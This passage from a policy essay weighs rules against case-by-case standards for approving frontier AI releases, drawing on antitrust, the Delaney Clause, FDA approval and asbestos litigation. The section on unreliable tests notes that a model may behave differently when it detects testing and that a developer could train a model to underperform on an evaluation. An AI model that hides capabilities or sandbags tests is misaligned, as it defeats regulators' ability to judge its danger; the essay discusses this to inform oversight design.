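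Kaplow pointed out that a rule can be as complicated as its drafters like, so it need not be crude. A speed limit can vary with the weather and the type of vehicle. A ban on models like Heron could exempt hosted services for hospitals, or apply only while a certain class of flaw remains common. Each refinement makes the rule fit better but takes more work to write. Lawmakers can't write in facts that nobody knows yet, whereas an official applying a standard can use whatever has been learned since the standard was written. That is the best argument for standards in a field that changes this fast. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development in the United Kingdom.

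### Why price-fixing gets a flat ban

American antitrust law uses both methods. Courts judge most agreements between companies by their effects on competition, under a standard called the "rule of reason". But when competitors agree on the prices they will charge, the agreement is illegal per se, meaning that the court won't consider evidence that it did some good.

The Supreme Court explained why in Trenton Potteries (1927). The defendants, who made about 82 per cent of the country's vitreous pottery bathroom fixtures, had agreed on prices and wanted the jury to consider whether those prices were reasonable. The Court refused, because a price that is reasonable today may become unreasonable when conditions change, and judges would have to keep checking. In Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society (1982), doctors had agreed on maximum fees and argued that this kept medical costs down. The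 Court still held the agreement illegal. It accepted that a flat ban prohibits some agreements a full inquiry would have found reasonable, in return for certainty and cheaper litigation.

The same courts hear detailed evidence about mergers, and it makes sense to treat them differently from price-fixing. A merger combines factories, staff and research as well as prices, so banning it may prevent something valuable. Competitors who stop fixing prices usually lose nothing except the higher prices. The Supreme Court has also generally wanted experience with a practice before banning it outright, and judges had already seen many price-fixing cases.

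Most AI capabilities are more like mergers, in that they can help or harm. The ability that lets Heron break into a hospital's network also lets the hospital find its own weak points, and regulators have no long record of releases to learn from. Particular uses of a model can be more like price-fixing. Hardly anyone would lose a legitimate benefit if the law banned using AI to plan a nerve-gas attack. A flat ban is therefore easier to justify for a narrowly described use than for an ability, although a ban on use does little to stop a terrorist who intends to break the law.

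Even the scope of the ban on price-fixing is disputed. In Broadcast Music (1979) the Court considered a licence that gave broadcasters the right to play millions of songs for a single fee. Competing composers were in effect selling at an agreed price, but the Court declined to apply the ban, partly because no composer could have offered such a licence alone. So although lawyers can't defend price-fixing by arguing that it is beneficial, they can still argue that their client's arrangement doesn't count as price-fixing. The Court has also changed its mind about which agreements to ban outright. It banned manufacturers from setting minimum resale prices in 1911, then moved such agreements to the rule of reason in 2007, after economists had shown that some of them help competition.

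### When the cruder test does less damage

Suppose 100 models come up for approval, of which 20 would do more harm than good. An authority that weighs each case wrongly allows a quarter of the harmful models and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the beneficial ones. A fixed rule based on a single test wrongly allows only 5 per cent of the harmful models but blocks 20 per cent of the beneficial ones. Each beneficial model blocked costs society 2 billion dollars. The bottom three rows show the total cost of the errors for different costs of allowing a harmful model:

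| | Weighing each case | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful models allowed | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Beneficial models blocked | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Total if each harmful model costs $2 billion | $18 billion | $34 billion |
| Total if each costs $6 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Total if each costs $60 billion | $308 billion | $92 billion |

The rule makes 17 mistakes and the authority makes 9, but the rule still does far less damage overall when a harmful release is very damaging. It prevents four wrongful approvals but adds twelve wrongful refusals, so the two methods tie when a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is also the ratio for Heron when the experts disagreed about the chance of an attack.

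The result depends on how common harmful models are. If only 2 of the 100 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the rule would prevent 0.4 wrongful approvals on average and cause 14.7 extra refusals. The rule would then be justified only if a wrongful approval did at least about 37 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Lawmakers should therefore apply a flat ban only to a group in which a large share of the models are dangerous.

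The rule must also be good at catching harmful models. If the test missed 6 of the 20, the rule would do worse than the authority on both kinds of error, so it would be the worse choice regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

A supporter of weighing could object that the authority in the table is too lenient. Given the same test result, it could demand stronger proof from developers when a mistake would do serious harm, as the formula for the standard of proof recommends. In theory, an authority that weighs perfectly never does worse than a rule, because it can copy the rule whenever the rule is right. The case for a ban is that officials weigh imperfectly. Developers supply most of the evidence on benefits, ministers and lobbyists can press for a favourable result, and a weak estimate of a tiny probability can decide the outcome. A ban removes most of these sources of error, but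 it also leaves officials no chance to notice when a particular model is harmless.

### How existing laws word the test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest prohibitions in AI law. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain practices outright, including building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils from their faces or voices. An employer can't defend inferring employees' emotions by proving that it raised productivity. These bans apply to what people do with AI and don't limit how powerful a model may be, so Heron's developer could release it without breaching any of them.

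Some of the bans still require a good deal of judgment. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also generally forbids the police to use live face recognition in public places, but lets member states permit it for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent threat to life. Before using it, the police must weigh how much harm would follow if they didn't against what its use would mean for the rights of everyone affected.

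Article 7 provides for benefits to be considered at an earlier stage. When the European Commission decides whether to add a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems, whose makers must meet extra requirements, it must consider the size and likelihood of the use's benefits, among other factors. This follows Kaplow's model of a rule. The Commission weighs the whole category when it writes the list, and a company whose product is on the list can't escape the requirements by proving that its own product is especially useful.

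Two US bills contained more generally worded bans on dangerous releases. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to make a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. New York's RAISE bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a similar test.

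This wording works as a standard, although it looks like a prohibition. American negligence law often treats a risk as unreasonable if the burden of taking a precaution was less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947. When the precaution is withholding a model, the burden includes the benefits people would lose. Heron's developer could therefore have argued under either bill that 2 billion dollars of expected harm was reasonable given 4 billion of benefits. A court would have had to decide whether those benefits were real, much as in a merger case.

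Neither test became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban. According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals tend to fail, while modest ones that mirror industry practice tend to pass.

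California's SB 53 of 2025 and the amended New York law mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they have published. Singer and colleagues describe the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. In one sense this is a rule, because an official can check whether a company did what it said it would, but the company chooses the threshold. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such frameworks sometimes didn't make clear who had the authority to decide and lacked numerical thresholds, which leaves officials with no number to check the company against.

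The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, decide in advance what they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for company policies, shows how this might work. The company compares its risk assessment with the tiers, adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the assessment is, and releases the model only if the result is acceptable. In the November revision, which draws mainly on the code, METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

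Lawmakers find "acceptable" the hardest word to define. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in the law. If a law doesn't define the word, the people who apply the law will decide how much risk the public should bear, and they may weigh benefits without admitting it.

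### Proposals for new prohibitions

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on prohibited AI uses and behaviors by the end of 2026, and to enforce the agreement. The call gave examples, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons or letting AI systems copy themselves without permission, but left governments to choose the lines. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also left open the most difficult part, which is how an inspector would tell that somebody had crossed a line.

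Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress on 8 December 2026 for a law under which the government would test the most advanced models and could halt or delay their release (ABC News, *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'*, 2026). According to Constantin (*Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, 2026), Smith also wants to put two uses of AI off limits to private companies: applications designed to break encryption, and autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight.

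Microsoft's longer paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), is more cautious. Its executive summary calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. The paper's approach is closer to a series of capability thresholds than to a fixed prohibition. For autonomous AI research, it recommends graduated boundaries, with stronger safeguards and limits as autonomy, capability and risk increase. It also recommends that Congress give officials escalating powers in advance, from demanding more information and testing to, where necessary, restricting computing power or imposing stronger public control.

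*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a four-page proposal from November, relies entirely on such a ladder. US agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards that each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that safeguards met these requirements. The proposal doesn't forbid release at any level, so a developer could presumably release even the most dangerous model if its safeguards were strong enough.

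Other proposals mix the two methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a rules-based procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model when its developer violates clear standards or when the model poses "substantial risks to public safety". Whether a developer violated a clear standard could be a matter of fact, but deciding whether a risk is "substantial" takes as much judgment as deciding whether it is "unreasonable". A July 2026 bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would require as much judgment, because it would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm". A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would combine the power to block unsafe models with a duty of care,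 which is a standard by definition.

### The Delaney Clause

For almost seventy years, the United States has banned some food additives regardless of their benefits. In 1958 Congress required companies to prove that new food additives were safe. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause under which no additive found to cause cancer in people or animals could count as safe. The clause applied regardless of the dose or how useful the additive was. Congress passed a matching clause for colourings in 1960.

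The ban was a reasonable choice at the time. Scientists had no dependable way to estimate the cancer risk from a very small dose, so an official who tried to weigh it would have been guessing. The public also loses little when it goes without a particular food dye, so wrongful refusals (see the table above) did little harm.

Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces of a substance, and laboratories tested more chemicals by feeding animals enormous doses. This increased the number of substances the clause could apply to, even though its wording had not changed.

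The first major embarrassment came in 1977, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed a diet containing 5 per cent saccharin. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress suspended the ban before the end of the year and required a warning label instead. Later research indicated that saccharin caused the rats' tumours by a mechanism that doesn't apply to people, and in 2000 Congress repealed the label requirement.

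The FDA then tried to make its own exception for trivial risks. It wanted to allow two dyes in drugs and cosmetics, and estimated that the lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 9 million from one and 1 in 19 billion from the other. If all 240 million Americans then alive had used the second dye, the chance of even one case would have been about 1 in 80. In Public Citizen v. Young (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA because the law Congress had passed allowed no exception.

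The clause may even have increased the danger from pesticides. It applied to residues that became concentrated in processed food, and regulators enforced it mainly against new products. Farmers went on using older pesticides approved under looser rules, while regulators could refuse a new one with a much smaller cancer risk. A 1987 National Research Council report called this the "Delaney paradox". In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm instead, replacing a rule with a standard.

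The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to ban Red No. 3 from food because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the evidence did not show a danger to people. The FDA had banned the dye from cosmetics for the same reason in 1990, but it stayed legal in food for another 35 years, even though the clause was supposed to leave officials no choice.

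Defenders of the clause can fairly reply that it kept some carcinogens out of food without years of argument about each one, and that an estimate like 1 in 19 billion depends on assumptions nobody can check. Its main fault was that it applied to any substance found to cause cancer, without specifying a quantity, so every improvement in testing made the law stricter. A ban on AI models that "can help" with a cyberattack would have the same fault, since evaluators who try hard enough can get a little help from almost any model.

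### Finding something to measure

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on the computing power used in training. Belfield explains that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, as does the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, any developer above that threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and those that also have $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have further duties. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk unless the developer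 can show otherwise.

Computing power measures the effort that went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to its danger. According to Belfield, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American one. A small model trained only on biological data might be more useful to a terrorist than its computing power would suggest. Computing power is therefore a sensible basis for choosing which models to examine but a poor one for banning them, because these errors are much less tolerable when crossing the line means a ban than when it means extra paperwork or a government test.

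METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that most companies' own policies use capability thresholds. The November framework would set such thresholds nationally, using nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as models. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can add up. Biosafety levels rely more on experts' judgment of how a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. AI hazard levels would also have to rely more on expert judgment, at least at first.

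Some proposed limits cover things that nobody can measure yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not exist. Smith's second prohibition illustrates the problem. On a literal reading, nobody would ever break it, because no company has unlimited computing power and almost any company could have a person sign off on each new model without understanding it. A usable version would need numbers, such as a limit on how much computing power AI agents may use for research before a named person reviews the results.

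The wording of the first prohibition has a different gap. A general-purpose model very good at mathematics might be able to break encryption even though nobody designed it to. Lawmakers could close the gap by banning the ability itself, but that could also ban the best mathematical models, including those that cryptographers need to check whether a new code is safe.

### Tests that give the wrong answer

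A rule based on a test is only as reliable as the test. Tests can miss abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Even without these problems, the result depends partly on chance. Suppose the law bans any model that takes over the network in at least five of ten attempts. A model that would succeed 40 per cent of the time in the long run has a 37 per cent chance of being banned, and one that would succeed 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of being allowed. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50 successes, those chances fall to about 3 and 2 per cent.

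Running more attempts is an easy remedy, provided that the authority runs them itself or sees all the results. If the developer of the more dangerous model could take the ten-attempt test five times and submit the most favourable result, its chance of avoiding the prohibition would rise from 17 to 60 per cent. A developer could also train the model to do badly on that test, which would make the result look reassuring without much reducing the danger. The authority can keep some of its tasks secret and change them regularly, but this makes the law less predictable.

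The safety margin in METR's template allows for errors the authority can't remove. If the concern is a model that succeeds half the time, the law might set the limit at three in ten. A lower limit blocks more harmless models, so when lawmakers write the rule, they again have to decide how bad that is compared with approving a dangerous one.

### Lines that age

Belfield writes that governments mean to raise the computing threshold over time so that it still covers only a few frontier models. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A threshold left at 10^26 would then cover many ordinary products.

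But developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount required halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years with 1.25 × 10^25. A single computing threshold therefore can't both cover only the leading developers, which requires raising it over time, and catch a particular danger, which requires lowering it. Covering only the leading developers is a suitable aim for a requirement to submit models for testing, but a threshold based on what the model can do is better for catching a particular danger.

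Capability thresholds also become outdated. Once people can download an open model with Heron's ability, a ban on Heron as a hosted service mostly keeps it from defenders. As happened with pesticides, an old model could stay on sale because it predated the law, while the law blocked a safer replacement that scored slightly higher on the capability test. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to apply the threshold to models already in use, which they can do for hosted services but not for published weights.

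Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for compulsory vetting of frontier models, recommends that decisions to block a model be time-limited and reversible as far as possible. Prohibitions themselves could also expire after a year unless the authority renewed them, which would prevent them from lingering for decades like the Delaney Clause. But a prohibition might then lapse because of political deadlock while the danger remained. It would be safer to keep the ban in force and require the authority to publish a new justification every year. The EU has adopted part of this approach by requiring the Commission to review the AI Act's list of banned practices annually. Only new legislation can change that list, but the Commission can adjust the computing threshold by itself.

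### Exceptions that bring weighing back

The public tolerated the Delaney Clause until it threatened something people wanted. A ban on AI models would probably meet the same pressure the first time it blocked a model that hospitals wanted. If the law then allowed exceptions where the benefits "clearly outweigh" the risks, every developer with a blocked model would claim one. Officials would again have to judge forecasts of benefits, with all the difficulties that competition authorities have had.

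Lawmakers can write exceptions that depend on facts instead. The ban on Heron could exempt a hosted service for organisations on a published list of hospitals and utilities, for no more than six months and with every session logged. Officials would only need to check the list, the dates and the logs, because whoever compiled the list would already have weighed the benefits against the risks.

Microsoft's proposal contains two exceptions of this factual kind. Its two forbidden uses would be off limits only to private companies. Constantin reports that Smith told CNBC that the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory by 2029 or 2030. In that case, the ban would restrict who may do the dangerous research, but the government would still have to weigh, possibly in secret, whether to do it at all.

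The other exception would exempt open-weight models from the compulsory government tests, to spare smaller developers rules that they can't meet. This partly addresses a suspicion raised by Endicott (2026) in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, that a large company is backing rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The exemption may do little harm as long as open-weight models trail the frontier. But if a developer published the weights of a frontier model, officials would have no test result for a release that, unlike other kinds, can't be reversed. An exemption based on the developer's size or the model's measured ability would protect small companies without that risk.

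## What other regulators' attempts at weighing show

A fixed limit on harm has never been practical for medicines, because almost every useful drug harms somebody. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead weighs each drug's benefits against its risks, and it approves about 50 new drugs a year. American officials have also tried to weigh the good and bad effects of chemicals, financial rules, virus research and open AI models. Those attempts went less smoothly, because of problems that an AI regulator would probably face too.

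### How the FDA weighs a drug

US law puts the burden of proof on the drug company, which since 1962 has had to show in well-controlled trials that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. The company tests the drug on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on larger groups of patients, and sends the results to the FDA, whose staff reanalyse them.

The reviewers ask how serious the condition is, how well existing treatments work, what benefit the trials showed, what the risks are, and whether doctors can manage those risks. For each question they write down the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusion, but there is no formula for combining the answers.

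Suppose a company gives a new drug to 500 heart patients and the standard treatment to another 500. Within a year, 50 patients on the new drug die, compared with 75 on the standard treatment. But 20 on the new drug have serious bleeding, compared with 5 on the standard treatment. For every 100 patients, the new drug prevents 5 deaths and causes 3 serious bleeds. Even without a common unit for deaths and bleeds, the reviewers can see that most patients would accept this tradeoff, and the same patients bear the risk and stand to benefit. With an AI release, the people who bear the risk can be entirely different from those who benefit.

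The FDA also judges a drug for a stated use. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because its maker's safety evidence did not satisfy her. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that only registered doctors prescribed it and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. The new use offered a larger benefit, and the conditions cut the risk. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but they still have to decide that it suits the patient.

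Drug trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that a trial giving the drug to 3,000 people will produce no cases. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It approved Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, in November 2004. Three months later the makers suspended sales because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The drug returned in 2006 with a compulsory register of patients. An AI authority could similarly monitor a hosted model and have it suspended or restricted if problems emerged, but it could not do this with a model whose weights had been published.

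Follow-up after approval is the weakest part of the FDA's system. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 further studies of those drugs, and five years later they had completed 26, or 31 per cent. A company that delays a trial before approval also delays its own sales, but after approval it has much less reason to hurry. An AI regulator that approves a model on the promise of later studies should expect similar delays, unless the approval lapses when the developer fails to deliver them.

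### What AI lacks

People often compare approving AI models to approving drugs, and White House officials did so in the spring of 2026. Carpenter (a historian of the FDA) and Ezell asked which features of the drug industry make approval workable for drugs. They took no position on whether approval is a good policy for drugs or anything else.

Part of the answer is that the FDA's powers reinforce each other. Companies follow its rules on testing because they need its permission to sell. They also want a good reputation with the agency, because much of their future profit depends on drugs it hasn't approved yet. This would carry over well to AI developers, who come back with a new model every few months. Other features carry over less well:

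| What helps the FDA | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product it can define | The molecule is the same for every patient | Developers and customers change a model with further training and new tools |
| Companies it can identify | A sponsor registers each drug before human trials | The leading developers are well known, but many firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure the danger | Large samples, and harms that doctors recognise | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
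| A view of the testing | Clinics, funders and outside scientists take part | Developers can test in private and record what they like |
| Control of unapproved products | Doctors and insurers mostly avoid them | Users can download models from abroad |

Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious problems to be the missing indicators and the difficulty of enforcement. Testers also tend to look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

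Defining the product could cause constant disputes. If a hospital supplier connects an approved model to a tool that searches for software flaws, the combination may be able to do things that nobody tested. An authority that required a new application for every such change would receive more applications than it could handle, but if it required none, its approval would cover products it had never examined. It could require a new review only when a change raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test by a stated amount.

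Castro rejects the comparison with drugs altogether, arguing that a drug is a physical thing that enters the body, whereas a model is an information product, closer to software or a book, and American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it beforehand. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. The argument is persuasive for a model that mostly writes text, but much less so for Heron, which can take over a company's network and leave a hospital without its records. Castro would rather spend the effort on fixing insecure software, but a government can do that and also review releases.

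The FDA's history, which Carpenter and Ezell also tell, offers a different reply. In 1906 the agency's predecessor could only remove bad drugs from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after public crises and alongside advances in statistics and clinical trials. Much of what makes drug approval workable today grew up with the regulation, including the departments drug companies created to deal with regulators. AI could follow the same path, starting with compulsory registration and incident reports. But the FDA had decades to learn, and drug disasters ended when doctors stopped prescribing the drug.

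The history of drug regulation is also somewhat reassuring about foreign competition. Carpenter and Ezell report that European regulators, who began with weaker standards than the American ones, moved towards the American approach, although many people had expected such differences to start a race to the bottom. Many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. But drug companies need permission in each country where they want to sell, while somebody who publishes a model's weights needs no permission from the countries where people download them.

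An AI regulator could monitor a product after release more closely than the FDA can. A drug company can't see what happens to each patient, but the developer of a hosted model can log every session. A regulator able to inspect those logs might spot misuse within days, while drug regulators often wait for doctors to send in reports.

### The asbestos ban

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk". The burden of proof was on the agency, whereas in drug approval it is on the manufacturer. The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because scientists had agreed since the 1960s that it caused cancer. In 1989, after ten years of work that produced a 45,000-page record, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in stages.

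EPA expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives over 13 years, depending on whether it discounted future deaths, at a cost of 450 to 800 million dollars. That is 2.2 to 5.4 million dollars per life, or very roughly 6 to 14 million in today's money. The ban as a whole was a close case when judged against the usual value of about 10 million per life.

The averages hid large differences, which came out when manufacturers challenged the ban in the federal appeals court in New Orleans. The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) went through the agency's own figures for individual products:

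| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for most of the benefit, more than 102 lives saved, at a far lower cost per life. The judges were tempted to uphold that part of the ban. But engineers commissioned by EPA had warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not stop older cars as well, and the agency had not estimated how many people would die in the resulting crashes. It had made much the same omission with asbestos pipe. EPA conceded that making PVC, the likely substitute, might carry a similar cancer risk, and the court wrote that "a death is a death," whichever product causes it.

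An authority that refuses to approve Heron's release would face the same question about substitutes. If Heron's customers switched to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, the refusal might leave everyone less safe. EPA argued that action on a known danger shouldn't wait for studies of every alternative. But the court required the agency to examine a substitute only when someone had produced credible evidence that it was dangerous, which is a sensible way to limit the inquiry.

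The law also required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of making the risk acceptable. The agency had compared a total ban with no new rules, and had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. An AI regulator would do the same if it compared full release with refusal and ignored a staged release. The court was right that this leaves out the option most likely to be best. But its remedy, calculating the costs and benefits of each measure starting with the mildest, could take a small agency years.

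EPA lost partly because it counted only the deaths avoided in the first 13 years and called the rest "unquantified benefits", although asbestos often takes decades to kill. A 20-year-old worker would still have been at risk more than 30 years after the calculation ended. When the agency cited the later deaths avoided to justify the cost, the court replied that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but were not a "trump card". The Canadian rule in *Tervita* was stricter, giving unmeasured harm no weight, but both rules tend to favor whatever is easy to count.

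Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as an example of how judges can prevent wasteful regulation, since no substance is completely safe or completely unsafe. Others concluded that if EPA couldn't ban asbestos under this law, it couldn't ban anything. EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same power for 25 years. The 1989 rule still bans new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Its ban on five older kinds of product, including flooring felt and some types of paper, also survived.

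Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, uses archival records to dispute the usual account, in which cost-benefit analysis made the asbestos ban impossible. The records show that EPA quarreled at length with the White House budget office over whether EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos, and that EPA refused to put a money value on many of the benefits. Rothschild argues that EPA already had the information to justify the ban and didn't use it. This is persuasive for the ban as a whole, but less so for pipe and shingles, where the lives saved after 2000 would have had to be several times the number saved earlier to justify a ban.

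### Taking cost out of the finding

Congress accepted the usual account when it rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors". Congress also dropped the duty to choose the least burdensome measure. The agency considers costs afterward, when it chooses restrictions, but these must be strong enough to remove the unreasonable risk. It can exempt critical uses for a limited time.

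Congress could require the same sequence for AI. An authority would first decide whether Heron is dangerous, using only evidence about danger, and then consider benefits when choosing among a staged release, extra safeguards and refusal. A developer's promises about curing diseases would not affect its finding on whether the model can break into a network. But officials would still have to decide what "unreasonable" means, and the law gives them little guidance once costs are excluded.

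By the 2010s the states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and the industry wanted a single federal system to replace them. To win Republican votes for the new law, Democrats let federal rules override more of those state laws. Rothschild thinks they gave up too much for a change that didn't address the real problem, since EPA still struggles to estimate how many people a chemical harms.

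In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the ban covers brake blocks, gaskets and the asbestos filters that some factories use to make chlorine, with deadlines of months to years. The agency began reconsidering the ban in 2025 but dropped the effort that July.

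The ban is still in force. Chemical industry associations had argued that it went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups had argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because none of these groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. Gelman notes that no earlier asbestos ban under this law had survived an appeal. But the court never considered whether EPA's evidence was good enough, so the case doesn't show that the 2016 law solved the problem.

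A case from two months earlier suggests that it didn't. Methylene chloride is a solvent that can kill people who breathe too much of it. During President Trump's first term, EPA examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk in 47 (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Under President Biden, the agency made a single finding for the whole chemical, banned 40 uses and set strict exposure limits for the other 13. In September 2026, a different panel of the Fifth Circuit threw out the entire rule.

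The journalist Steven Jones reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (2026) that the judges objected to the single finding and held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use it restricts. They also found no good evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. An AI regulator faces a similar choice when it decides whether to assume that a model's safeguards work. If it tests Heron with the safeguards off and treats the result as the risk of a hosted release, a court might ask why it ignored the safeguards. To answer, the regulator would need records of how often people get past them.

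Taking costs out of the finding therefore shifted the dispute to the evidence of risk, which companies can contest just as hard. The agency can also change its position. In May 2025 it told the court that it would no longer defend two of its positions in the methylene chloride case, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The agency also proposed new procedures that would let it leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

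How closely judges review an agency's decision depends on the statute. Under the chemicals law, they must ask whether "substantial evidence" supports a rule, which the Fifth Circuit called more demanding than the usual test of whether an agency acted arbitrarily. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* describes a recent case under a different law, in which another federal court rejected a challenge to EPA's cost-benefit analysis of those two long-lasting industrial chemicals. A single phrase in an AI approval law may determine which test judges apply.

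### Guesswork in finance

A financial rule can prevent a crisis that would cost trillions, but nobody can run a trial to see whether it does. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), the legal scholar John Coates examined attempts to quantify the costs and benefits of six such rules, including accounting controls for American companies, limits on banks' trading, international rules on bank capital and British mortgage reforms. He concluded that precise and reliable figures could not be produced and that the estimates amounted to guesses. The data were poor, researchers could not separate a rule's effects from other changes in the markets, and estimates of the largest effects depended on disputed models of the whole economy.

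The estimated benefit of the capital rules can depend heavily on one assumption. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, reviewed estimates of what a banking crisis costs. The estimates ranged from 19 to 158 per cent of a year's national output, depending largely on whether output eventually returns to its pre-crisis trend. If stricter rules lower the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point, the benefit is therefore between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent of output each year. The committee also had to estimate how much the rules would lower that chance.

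Regulators can badly misjudge costs too, even though these are supposed to be the easy part to estimate. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required companies to report on their accounting controls in 2003, it expected compliance to cost each company about $91,000 a year on average, not counting the auditors' extra work. In a 2005 survey, large companies put their first-year cost at more than $4 million on average. The figures cover different companies and expenses, but that explains only part of the gap.

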